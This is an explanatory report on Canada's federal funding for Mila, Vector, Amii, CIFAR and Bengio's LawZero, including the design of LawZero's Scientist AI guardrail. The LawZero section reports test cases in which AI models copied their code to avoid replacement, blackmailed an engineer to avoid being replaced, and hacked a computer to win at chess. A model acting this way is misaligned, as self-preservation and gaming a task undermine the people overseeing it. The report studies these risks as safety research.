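# Evan Solomon and Canada's AI research institutes: Mila, Vector, Amii and CIFAR

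## What are Mila, Vector, Amii and CIFAR, and what can the minister decide about them?

Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute) in Edmonton are Canada's three national AI institutes. They are non-profit research centres that work with nearby universities, train graduate students and help companies use artificial intelligence. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a Toronto non-profit that coordinates the research side of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the federal programme that has supported the institutes since 2017. Evan Solomon, a former journalist, has been responsible for the programme since May 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed him Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation.

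### Three cities, three professors

CIFAR began funding AI research in 1983, and the field was unfashionable for much of the time since then. The researchers CIFAR backed worked on machine learning, in which a program improves through experience instead of relying only on rules a programmer wrote. *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2022) describes how American companies went after Canadian professors and students once this approach started to work. In March 2013, Google bought DNNresearch, a year-old start-up that University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton had founded with two graduate students. University administrators and Canadian executives lobbied Ottawa for money to keep professors and students in Canada.

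The federal budget of March 2017 gave CIFAR $125 million (amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked US$) to recruit and train researchers between 2017 and 2022. No other country had yet announced a national AI strategy. David McFarlane, then policy director to the innovation minister, told Hemmadi that the spending was easy to support inside government, but that choosing locations was harder because of "active regional lobbies". The government settled on three hubs, each with a pioneer in the top scientific job: Hinton at Vector, Yoshua Bengio at Mila and Richard Sutton at Amii. Hinton and Bengio were known for deep learning, which uses layered networks loosely modelled on neurons. Sutton's field is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Each institute also received substantial provincial money.

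The April 2021 budget added a second phase, $443.8 million for 2021 to 2031, and this time much of the money was for business. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of the strategy, itemized this phase in a 2022 evaluation of its own funding to CIFAR. The later top-ups appear in ISED's briefing book for Solomon, *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025).

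| Federal commitment | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one: chairs, institutes and training, through CIFAR | $125 million | 2017–22 |
| Phase two: academic talent, through CIFAR | $162.2 million | 2021–31 |
| Phase two: CIFAR's core research programmes | $48 million | 2021–31 |
| Phase two: the three institutes' work with companies | $60 million | 2021–26 |
| Phase two: industry clusters | $125 million | 2021–26 |
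| Phase two: computing for researchers | $40 million | 2021–26 |
| Phase two: technical standards | $8.6 million | 2021–26 |
| 2024 top-up: industry clusters | $150 million | three years from 2024–25 |
| 2024 top-up: the three institutes' work with companies | $24 million | two years from 2025–26 |

These lines add up to the $742 million in Solomon's briefing book. About half was for the chairs, the institutes and CIFAR's work with them. Another 37% was for the Global Innovation Clusters, industry consortia that pay for company projects. Solomon told MPs on 3 December 2025 that the strategy's investment was "billions of dollars", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research's *Evidence* (2025). That is too high for this programme. His officials' figure of $3 billion covers all federal spending since 2017 on AI research, talent and digital research infrastructure.

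### Who does what

The institutes share a mandate to do research, train students and work with industry, but differ mostly in their specialities. At Mila, Bengio and his colleagues developed Generative Flow Networks, a method that speeds up the search for new drug molecules. Mila also has a venture arm for scientists who want to start companies. Researchers at Vector worked on Aardvark Weather, an open-source forecasting model that ISED says needs a thousandth of the usual computing power. Amii's staff place students with companies to build AI tools, and its researchers have worked on wildfires and pipeline energy use.

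Solomon's favourite example of the arrangement is Martha White, a professor at the University of Alberta in Edmonton who holds one of the federal research chairs. She studied how reinforcement learning could run a water-treatment plant in Drayton Valley, then founded RL Core Technologies to commercialize the idea. Solomon told the committee that she had raised between $7 million and $10 million.

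CIFAR's researchers stay at their home universities, and it has no laboratory of its own. It supports AI alongside many other fields, including quantum materials, genetics and child development. Under the strategy, it approves the chairs, brings the three institutes together and organizes events on AI and society. It also helps lead research for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), a federal body. CIFAR has no authority over the industry clusters or the money for computing, but ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) found that some people in the field were confused about this.

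Solomon tends to describe the institutes through their founders. In an interview with Guly for *Universities ‘absolutely vital’ to Canada’s AI strategy, minister says*, he called Hinton, Bengio and Sutton the "godfathers of AI" and stressed that all three were still attached to the institutes. That is true, but other people manage them. Valérie Pisano is Mila's chief executive. Hugo Larochelle, a Université de Montréal professor, is now its scientific director, as The Logic noted when CIFAR renewed his chair. Bengio still held that post in early 2022, when Garth Gibson ran Vector, Cam Linke ran Amii and Sutton was Amii's chief scientific advisor. So a warning from Bengio or Hinton about the dangers of AI is not an institute's position, and LawZero, the safety organisation Bengio launched in June 2025, is separate from Mila.

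### From the budget to a professor

Federal money reaches a researcher in several steps. Cabinet puts a sum in the budget and Parliament approves the spending. ISED then signs a contract with CIFAR, called a contribution agreement, that sets out what the money is for and what CIFAR must report. CIFAR in turn signs agreements with the institutes. In the first phase, it passed 93% of the money to them and kept 7% for administration, coordination and its AI and society work.

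An institute then nominates a researcher as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and CIFAR approves the choice. The award lasts five years and CIFAR can renew it. Chairholders may spend it on graduate students, a supplement to their own salary, administrative costs and minor equipment. ISED's evaluators examined one institute's accounts from January 2019 to March 2021 and found that 42% of the chair money had gone to students and 40% to salary supplements. They took this as confirmation that much of the funding supports students, though almost as much raised the pay of professors whom foreign companies might otherwise have hired.

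A chair's funding does not cover a whole research group. In May 2026, the government and CIFAR put up $24 million to appoint or renew 42 chairs (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI talent*). That is about $570,000 each, or some $114,000 a year over five years. In ISED's earlier survey, 43 of 51 chairholders also had grants from the federal research councils.

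Since the second phase, ISED has also paid the institutes directly, rather than through CIFAR, to help companies adopt AI and turn research into products. Money for computing goes through the Digital Research Alliance of Canada. Funds announced in a budget may not be spent on schedule. In the two years to March 2024, the Alliance spent about $1.2 million of its $40 million. Procurement and disagreements over who would get the processors delayed most of the work by one to two years.

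### What Solomon controls

Solomon has no department of his own. A July 2025 cabinet order, the Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025), assigns him the staff of the Department of Industry, ISED's legal name. Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, heads that department.

Through ISED, the minister has most influence over the terms of the institutes' funding, which officials write into contribution agreements. The institutes may spend up to 15% on operations and maintenance, and ISED expects them to raise half their revenue from non-federal sources. ISED also set targets for the second phase, including 135 chairs and 450 engagements with companies by 2026. If the minister wants the institutes to do more for business or on safety, he can change these terms when an agreement comes up for renewal. He can also offer an institute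 new work, as Solomon did when Mila took on the government's open-source AI file while the funding was still under negotiation (Nichols, 2026, *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file*). He can also act on coordination. The people ISED interviewed for its 2025 evaluation called the lack of it a major gap and wanted the department to take a stronger role.

The minister does not set the budget. Every line in the table above came from a federal budget or an economic statement, which cabinet decides and the finance minister presents. He also does not run the institutes, whose boards choose their executives and priorities, or pick the chairholders. Once funded, chairholders have a good deal of freedom. ISED's evaluators counted this as a strength of the programme and gave AI safety as an example of a topic researchers could move to quickly.

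The provinces are the other limit on his power. Non-federal sources (provinces, industry partners and service fees) supplied 47% of Amii's revenue, 53% of Mila's and 52% of Vector's. Alberta alone committed $50 million to Amii in July 2026 (Kervin, 2026, *Alberta puts $50 million behind Amii's AI research*). An institute with that backing can turn down a federal request, at least for a while. But the direct federal money for the institutes' work with companies came in short instalments, the last covering only the two years to March 2027. The institutes therefore already needed a renewal when Solomon took office, and in June 2026 they and CAISI received commitments of more than $200 million (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*).

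### What the first eight years produced

The programme met its goals for professors and students. CIFAR named its first 29 chairs in 2018, and there were 105 by March 2021 and 129 in 2023–24. Of the 105, a little over half were new recruits, and the rest were researchers the programme had helped to keep. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers under institute members rose from 504 in 2017–18 to 1,431 in 2020–21. These counts come from programme data in ISED's two evaluations. An Accenture report commissioned by CIFAR gave similar figures, 109 chairs and more than 1,200 students trained in 2019.

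It is harder to know how much of this would have happened anyway. In ISED's 2025 evaluation, 61% of the chairholders who answered a survey had considered a job abroad, and 42% said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Their answers deserve somewhat less weight because they receive that money. ISED's 2022 evaluators acknowledged this problem and also found double-counting and implausibly high values in data researchers reported to CIFAR.

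The evidence on research quality conflicts. Solomon told MPs that the chairs rank third in the world for impact per researcher, behind Google and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and ahead of MIT and Stanford. The claim is in his briefing book, where ISED didn't say who produced the ranking or how. CIFAR picks its chairs for their excellence, so they ought to beat the average researcher at a large university, if that is the comparison. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank with no stake in the programme, counted where the world's most elite AI researchers (the top 0.5%) worked. Canada had 10% of them in 2019, second only to the United States, and 3% in 2022, which put it sixth. ISED says Canada kept growing while other countries grew faster. That may well be right, but the lead that the 2017 strategy was meant to protect still shrank.

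The commercial results are modest. Chairholders who answered ISED's survey reported 18 spin-off companies. Mila counted 46 start-ups as members in 2020–21, 16 of which had begun there. Solomon also cites the 1,800 companies that CIFAR and the institutes say they have supported since 2021. They put the private investment that came with this support at $37 million, or roughly $20,000 per company. Amii reported that all its industry partners had a new or improved product, service or process. In surveys of partners across the three institutes, 53% of respondents had developed at least one new AI tool, but only 20% to 30% of partners replied.

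Before Solomon became minister, people were already complaining that Canada pays for the science and foreigners collect the profits. Louis Têtu, chief executive of the Quebec software company Coveo, told Hemmadi in 2022 that Canada had become "the chief engineering branch of the world". He pointed to a McGill professor who ran Facebook's Montreal laboratory. At the time, Hinton worked for Google, Sutton worked for its sister company DeepMind, and Bengio had a role with ServiceNow, an American firm that had bought his Montreal start-up, Element AI. Gibson, then at Vector, answered that Canadian companies "didn't know what to do with" the technology when it arrived, and that 35 of Vector's 46 industry sponsors were Canadian. Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, noted that the researchers publish their work, so anyone can profit from it.

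ISED's evidence supports much of Têtu's complaint, but it suggests the weakness is largely outside the institutes. Many Canadian AI firms move abroad or sell their intellectual property, mostly to American companies. Foreign investors supplied 62% of venture capital in 2022–23, and only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024. The programme spent its first four years hiring professors, which could not have fixed these problems, and the commercial projects in its second phase were slow to start.

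Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative MP, raised the complaint with Solomon at the December 2025 hearing and asked how he planned to keep the returns from Canadian research in Canada. He pointed to the $300 million fund that helps smaller firms buy computing power, a planned supercomputer, and investment in companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models. He also cited a study that puts AI's contribution to the Canadian economy at $100 billion. He called it "an independent study by Deloitte", although he had earlier told the committee that Deloitte produced it with the Vector Institute. The figure covers AI as a whole, so it does not show what the strategy added or how much of the profit stayed in the country.

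## What did the institutes ask for, and what did they get?

In July 2025, two months after Solomon took office, Mila, Vector, Amii and CIFAR jointly asked him for $434 million. AI for All, the national strategy that Carney launched on 4 June 2026, promised the institutes more than they had sought for their work with companies, and many more research chairs. But the strategy did not say how much the chairs would cost, so it is still uncertain how much of the $434 million the institutes got.

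### The request

Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, published the details in January after The Logic obtained the proposal through an access to information request. It had four parts:

- $186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036
- $108 million to renew the programmes that help companies adopt AI and turn research into products
- $75 million for a fund that would invest in companies founded by scientists
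- $65 million to administer and operate the strategy

The institutes suggested taking the $75 million for the venture fund from an existing federal programme, the Venture Capital Catalyst Initiative, which supports private venture funds and which Ottawa had topped up with $1 billion in December 2024. They argued that the programme mostly helped later-stage investors, who have little reason to back very young companies with expensive research to do. Excluding the venture fund, they asked for $359 million.

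The proposal justified the chairs by citing an "unprecedented global war for AI talent". It named professors who had left Canadian universities for Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. It also warned that Canada would have no means of recruiting more researchers after March 2026, and noted that academics start looking for jobs up to a year in advance.

A chair helps an institute compete with rival universities more than with technology companies. In May 2026 a chair was worth about $114,000 a year. If chairholders still put about 40% of the money into their own pay, as they did at the one institute ISED examined, the supplement is roughly $46,000. That might matter to a professor with an offer from Zurich, but it is small compared with the pay packages the proposal attributed to the technology giants. In *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors ahead of strategy*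 (Hemmadi, 2026), CIFAR's Elissa Strome gave other reasons for coming to Canada: the quality of life and the chance to join a network of researchers. The May appointments included two recruits from New York University and one from Florida International University, so the programme could still attract people from abroad.

Professors who hold a chair can also start companies. In the same round, CIFAR renewed the chair of Jeff Clune, a University of British Columbia professor affiliated with Vector. He had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to develop AI that improves itself. Investors valued the company at US$4 billion.

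The March 2026 deadline was less firm than it appeared in the proposal. CIFAR still had $24 million to award in May, and funding for every existing chair until at least March 2027. The November 2025 budget had not addressed the request, but Solomon said the government was preparing a new strategy two years ahead of the scheduled renewal. Strome said this had been enough to keep the programme going, though she thought it would have been in trouble if the government had said nothing.

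For the company programmes, the institutes cited results. Three-quarters of participating firms had reported higher productivity, lower costs or some other operational benefit.

### How many chairs, and at what cost?

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the full text of AI for All, the Government of Canada promises to increase the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200". The starting figure was out of date, because CIFAR had reached 143 chairs two weeks earlier. Hemmadi and Osman (2026) counted from 143 in *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*. From that figure, the increase is at most 57. The "roughly 70" that McLauchlan reported is right only when counting from 130.

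The strategy's passage on the chairs gives no cost or end date. The launch announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) mentions "investments" in the chairs, also without a sum, and sets a five-year horizon for the strategy as a whole. On earlier funding, Solomon told MPs early in 2026 that almost $443 million was committed to chairs, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research*, but that figure was for the whole second phase of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, of which academic talent got $162.2 million.

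The May awards allow a rough estimate of what the chairs will cost. If CIFAR has 200 chairs to pay for from April 2027, at $114,000 a year each, and the 42 awards made in May cover their holders until 2031, the other 158 would cost about $72 million up to 2031. Keeping all 200 for another five years, to 2036, would add $114 million. The total is $186 million, exactly what the institutes requested. The match is partly luck, since some older awards run past 2027 and CIFAR will not fill every new place at once. But it suggests that "nearly 200" chairs is about what the institutes had in mind, and that the end date matters more than the number. Ottawa has granted this part of the request more or less in full if it pays until 2036, but well under half of it if it pays only until 2031.

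In November 2026 CIFAR named six new chairs and renewed at least one, according to McGill University. Two of the six, David Meger and AJung Moon, are at McGill and belong to Mila. Meger builds robots that learn to operate in places such as forests and oceans, and Moon develops methods for testing whether robots are safe before deployment. CIFAR had committed the last of its earlier money in May, so these appointments probably draw on new funds. If no one has left, there are now 149 chairs, and the government needs about 50 more to keep its promise.

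### Comparing the promise with the request

AI for All also commits $130 million to commercialization programmes at the three institutes and $50 million to CAISI. McLauchlan put the June commitments at "over $200 million". CAISI was not part of the institutes' request, and subtracting its $50 million leaves over $150 million for the institutes' own programmes.

That is about a third of the $434 million the institutes asked for, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The request for the chairs ran to 2036, while the strategy covers five years. The request also included a venture fund and administration, for which the strategy sets aside no money at the institutes. McLauchlan's total also leaves little room for the chairs. After subtracting the $130 million and CAISI's $50 million, the remainder would pay for one five-year term for the additional professors, at about $33 million,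 but not for renewing the existing ones as well.

*Canada's new AI strategy is ambitious and the hard part starts now*, a news analysis from the day of the launch, reports a much higher figure of "nearly $350 million" to expand the institutes. This number is not in the strategy's sections on research talent or commercialization, and it is unclear from the article whether it includes the $130 million. If it does, about $220 million is left for chairs and other support, and the institutes got almost all of the $359 million they had sought apart from the venture fund; if it does not, they got more than they asked for.

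The commercialization money is the easiest part to compare. The institutes asked for $108 million and got $130 million, though the period each amount covers has not been published. Spread over the strategy's five years, $130 million would be $26 million a year, about twice what Ottawa had been paying the institutes for this work.

But the government wants something slightly different for the money. The institutes had proposed to work with more firms, give them technical advice and introduce them to potential recruits. The strategy calls for that kind of help too, but also says the institutes "must convert more of their scientific breakthroughs into homegrown companies". Part of the $130 million will support founders-in-residence, entrepreneurs who build start-ups on research from the institutes. The strategy includes no equivalent of the $65 million requested for administration, though if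 ISED keeps its current rule that up to 15% may go to operations and maintenance, the institutes could spend nearly $20 million of the $130 million on those.

The recipients were pleased. In CIFAR's *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), its president, Stephen Toope, called the strategy "a powerful affirmation" of research and talent. He added that "sustained, long-term investment is essential", but the promise of extra chairs leaves open whether that investment will follow. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive and a member of the federal government's AI advisory council, said in University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* that the chairs would give universities "much needed support" in recruiting. Mila's Valérie Pisano told McLauchlan that talent was the core of the field and that Mila wanted its researchers to have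 the resources to work in Canada.

They were unlikely to criticize a minister they still had to negotiate contracts with, so their approval is weak evidence that the sums are adequate. Robert Asselin, who speaks for 15 large research universities, also praised the strategy, but those universities employ many of the chairholders, and Solomon's team had consulted him on the draft. The launch-day analysis was less favourable, noting that more chairs will do nothing about the 25% to 35% pay premium that draws Canadian AI workers to American jobs. That is a fair criticism of the strategy, but less so of the chairs, which were never meant to pay engineers in private companies.

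### The Venture Scientist Fund

While Ottawa was still considering the $75 million request, Mila went to private investors. In January 2026 it launched the Venture Scientist Fund with Inovia Capital, a Montreal venture capital firm. The fund is to invest in at least 55 start-ups that grow out of university research, in fields such as foundational AI and computing infrastructure. Mila leads the project, but start-ups from Amii and Vector can also apply.

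Mila and Inovia want to raise US$100 million for a venture capital fund. The Government of Canada's strategy calls it "a US$100 million early-stage venture capital fund", as if the money had already been raised. McLauchlan reported the day after the strategy came out that the fund was still "aiming to raise" that amount. There is no public figure for how much investors have put in so far. Even at full size, the fund could invest an average of only about US$1.8 million in each of 55 companies, before fees.

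Solomon told MPs that the partnership would give scientists seed funding and mentorship, and cited it as an example of efforts to keep ideas in Canada. It may well do that, but it is not federal funding for the institutes, so it should not be counted in what they received. The fund the institutes had proposed would have used public money, and they would have picked the companies with advice from a committee of investors. AI for All creates a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, but it is for companies already scaling up. A separate $750 million from the 2025 budget might reach younger firms, but Hemmadi and Osman found investment groups still arguing over which stage of company growth it should serve.

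### New jobs for Amii and Mila

Solomon also began using the institutes to carry out other parts of the strategy. In September 2026 he went to Edmonton to launch the National AI Literacy Initiative, a $13 million programme of free courses that Amii runs. The initiative's targets are up to one million post-secondary students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers, according to Friesen (2026) in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*. In June the government had spoken of training just over 3,000 educators.

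Amii was an obvious choice because it was already bringing AI lessons to 125,000 students at 25 universities and colleges. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, had given it $5 million for that work, or $40 a student. The federal programme has about $12 for each person it is meant to reach, which is enough for online courses but not for much teaching in person.

Mila's assignment is open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can usually download, alter and use for free. In the strategy, the Canadian government argues that countries relying on a few companies' closed systems risk being locked in to those suppliers. It promises to lead an international effort to fund open-source development "in the public interest", and to build a shared library of tools for researchers, small businesses and non-profits. It set no budget for these promises. On 17 September, at the ALL IN conference in Montreal,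 Solomon announced that Mila would work on them with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

He told reporters that Ottawa's payment was "in the tens of millions," according to McLauchlan, but declined to give the final number. Pisano confirmed that the talks were continuing. Mila had therefore accepted the work before it knew how much Ottawa would pay. That put it in a poor position to bargain, although Solomon would find it awkward to back out after publicly announcing the support.

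Vector appears to have no comparable assignment, since Solomon has not publicly given it a programme of its own. It shares in the $130 million and the chairs, and like the others it is supposed to contribute to AI literacy.

### Provincial money, and what is settled

Two provinces made their own commitments in 2026. Quebec gave Mila $36 million in February to sustain its research. Alberta will give Amii $50 million over five years from five ministries, according to *Alberta to invest $50 million into Amii over five years* (Nichols, 2026). Alberta expects practical returns, and Kervin lists shorter wait times, new jobs and intellectual property that stays in the province. If the three institutes split the federal commercialization money equally, Amii would get about $43 million, so Alberta's money may matter more to Amii's budget over the next few years than that part of AI for All. Ontario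 does not seem to have announced anything similar for Vector.

In the table, "promised" means that a government has announced the money. "Contracted" means that it falls under a funding agreement already in force.

| Sum | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $434 million | Chairs, company programmes, venture fund and administration | Requested from Ottawa, July 2025 |
| $24 million | 42 new or renewed chairs | Contracted, under CIFAR's earlier funding; awarded May 2026 |
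| No figure given | Increase to nearly 200 chairs | Promised by Ottawa, June 2026 |
| $130 million | Commercialization at the three institutes | Promised by Ottawa, June 2026 |
| $50 million | CAISI (not part of the institutes' request) | Promised by Ottawa, June 2026 |
| $13 million | AI literacy programme run by Amii | Promised by Ottawa; launched September 2026 |
| "Tens of millions" | Mila's open-source work | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
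| US$100 million | Venture Scientist Fund | Requested from investors; amount raised not public |
| $36 million | Mila's research | Promised by Quebec, February 2026 |
| $50 million | Amii, over five years | Promised by Alberta, July 2026 |

The institutes' existing federal money for work with companies runs out in March 2027. To avoid a gap, ISED needs to sign agreements for the $130 million by then.

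## Why is Ottawa paying for Yoshua Bengio's LawZero?

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, to build AI that is safe by design. Germany will pay part of this, but the full amount would be more than twice the $130 million that Mila, Vector and Amii will share for commercialization. Solomon has justified the money mainly as a way to build AI capacity that Canada controls. Bengio's own reason is that he expects the leading companies' systems to become dangerous and thinks he knows how to make a safer kind.

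### What worries Bengio

In *Introducing LawZero*, published at the launch, Bengio described tests that had alarmed him. In one, an AI model learned that a new version was about to replace it and secretly copied its code into the new version's system. In another, Anthropic's Claude 4 chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In a third, a model facing defeat at chess hacked the computer to win. Bengio takes these as early signs of a drive for self-preservation that nobody intended. Such tests put models in unusual situations, so they show that models can behave this way but are weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

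Bengio blames the way companies train their models. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, and he thinks it may also pick up human drives. Companies then reward it for answers that people like. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this makes models aim at the effects of their answers, which leads to flattery and to goals that no one chose.

Bengio has taken these concerns to governments. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on AI risks. Its second edition came out in February 2026. In October 2025, he and Geoffrey Hinton signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. With LawZero, he is also asking governments to pay for an alternative.

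In January 2026 Bengio told a reporter that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, attributed the change to a line of reasoning rather than a single breakthrough. Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. His work at LawZero had since made him "very confident" that developers can build AI without hidden goals, and he thought they could do it within "a reasonable number of years". He admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risks share his view.

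### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would predict and explain events without trying to cause them. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, summed up the idea as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" He compared Scientist AI to a weather model, which has no stake in whether it rains.

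In July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) set out the fuller design, which starts with the training data. Software would convert every source into statements that are either true or false. It would record measurements, proofs and computational results as facts, and almost everything else as something a person said. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the software would record as fact only that the society wrote it. The system would then estimate whether the claim itself is true.

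Developers would then train the central component, the Predictor, to give each statement a probability. The target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from some initial assumptions and all the evidence in the data. To explain why the Flat Earth Society made its claim, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true, which should keep it from learning only what people tend to say. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that people can inspect, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each.

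A restriction on training is supposed to keep the Predictor free of goals. Developers may reward it for matching the evidence in a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after it answers. A Predictor could learn, for example, that forecasting a bank's failure would cause a run on the bank, but its training would not reward it for causing or preventing the run.

The Predictor could then check actions proposed by other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on combining different safety controls, gives the example of an AI agent trying to install a software patch. A separate program first uses the Predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is with and without the patch. If the patch adds too much risk, the program blocks it.

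Bengio and colleagues measure the added risk as the increase in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. Suppose a hospital has a 0.1% chance of losing its records without the patch, and the designers have set the threshold at 1. If the Predictor estimates a 0.2% chance with the patch, the log-odds rise by 0.69 and the agent may go ahead. If it estimates 2%, they rise by about 3.0 and the program blocks the patch.

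This measure is stricter about rare disasters than about likely ones. A patch that raised the chance of harm from 30% to 40% would also pass, because the measure would rise by only 0.44, unless the designers chose a lower threshold. The rule also treats doing nothing as the safe choice. In a hospital, refusing a patch could leave a known security hole open, and the paper acknowledges that cases where inaction is risky need separate analysis.

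### What the safety case proves

In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the July paper, the organization called the work "a fundamental shift in the development of safe AI". The central theorem is more modest. Training involves chance, so it could produce many different Predictors. The authors call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit. They prove that:

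probability of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When untrained Predictors are sorted into groups with similar error scores, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply a group's share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

Nobody can directly calculate R or C for a real system, though. The proof takes only a few lines if you assume that C exists, so the safety case depends on the arguments that both numbers are small. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, and could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes a long series of coordinated mistakes.

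The paper's example is a mental health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 crucial replies to each. For this to happen, a Predictor acting as the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies as safe. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

But the mistakes might well have a common cause. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of flattery, say, could get most of the 10,000 replies wrong for that one reason. The paper describes its figure as illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, however, the example does not indicate how small R is.

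Even if both numbers are tiny, the theorem covers only dangers that arise inside the Predictor. It doesn't cover misuse of an honest Predictor by people, ordinary errors from too little data, or agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. The paper also has to assume that an ideal Predictor's guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable over a long series of decisions, because many small permitted risks can add up.

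The researchers report no experiments with a working Scientist AI. They give requirements for the software that labels the data but no finished algorithm, and they leave the main empirical tests to future work. In useful safety research that doesn't test Bengio's design, some of them have studied whether existing language models can detect noise in their own internal activity, an ability that might help a model detect when it is in training.

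### Can it stay free of goals and still compete?

Some critics doubt that removing the reward for outcomes would remove an AI's goals. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an online essay, predicts that Scientist AI would have the same kinds of failure as agentic AI, which acts on its own to achieve something. In a comment on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a discussion of the 2025 proposal on the forum LessWrong, a reader suggests that a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that any mismatch between its model of the world and reality could act like a persistent goal.

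Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal could do damage only through the Predictor's answers. To get a harmful plan past the guardrail, the Predictor would have to be consistently wrong about many related questions, and training penalizes those errors. The Explainer's written steps might also expose the plan. This argument is reasonable for plans that need many bad predictions, but not for a harm that needs only one small error, a case Bengio and colleagues exclude. They also concede that a Predictor might contain information that never appears in its written steps. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it.

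They argue that labelling the data adds information without removing any, so a good Scientist AI should be able to do whatever a language model can, given the same data and computing power. They present this as a requirement for whoever builds the system and have not tested it.

The theorem's limited scope is also a commercial problem, because the theorem applies to the Predictor, but the product most likely to compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's is an agent. Bengio told the World Economic Forum in 2025 that agents are where companies "can make the fast buck". Developers could build an agent around Scientist AI, with other software proposing actions and the Predictor checking them, but the theorem does not cover that combination.

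The design is also expensive. LawZero plans to train the Predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model, because those models learned from unlabelled text. This helps explain why LawZero needs so much computing power even though its main result so far is a mathematical argument.

### Aidan Gomez on the odds of extinction

In the weeks before governments announced the LawZero money at September's ALL IN conference, several researchers from large AI companies warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. On the eve of the conference, vandals broke windows at Mila and sprayed anti-AI graffiti on the building. At the conference, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to the researchers' warnings.

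Gomez said that a figure such as a 10% chance of extinction is a "gut vibe check" and "not a mathematical result", according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*. He thought such numbers misled the public. He was more concerned about cyberattacks and AI helping people make biological weapons, which he considered measurable risks.

Bengio does not seem to have answered Gomez directly, but his case for LawZero does not depend on a percentage. In his launch statement, he compared AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails and his family in the car. A driver can decide to slow down there without knowing the odds of a crash. Bengio thinks LawZero's work is justified because models already deceive people in tests and nobody knows how to make sure more advanced ones will be safe.

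Gomez is right that no one can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, but that does not mean the chance is small. He also runs a company, and talk of extinction may put off its customers. His objection is a problem for Scientist AI too, because the guardrail would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never happened. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the data may not contain enough information to do this well.

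### From US$30 million to $300 million

LawZero began inside Mila and incorporated separately in May 2025. It had US$30 million from donors when it launched the following month. Its backers include the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving, which both fund work on catastrophic risks. In August 2025 the Gates Foundation added a grant, whose size LawZero did not disclose. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) put the total at more than US$35 million by then.

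Government money came through Canada's new partnership with Germany. On 14 February 2026, Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, signed an AI declaration in Munich. It lists LawZero's research as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

Five days later, Solomon told an audience in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. He gave no amount, and LawZero said it could not yet specify how much it wanted. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the organization planned to grow to more than 200 staff.

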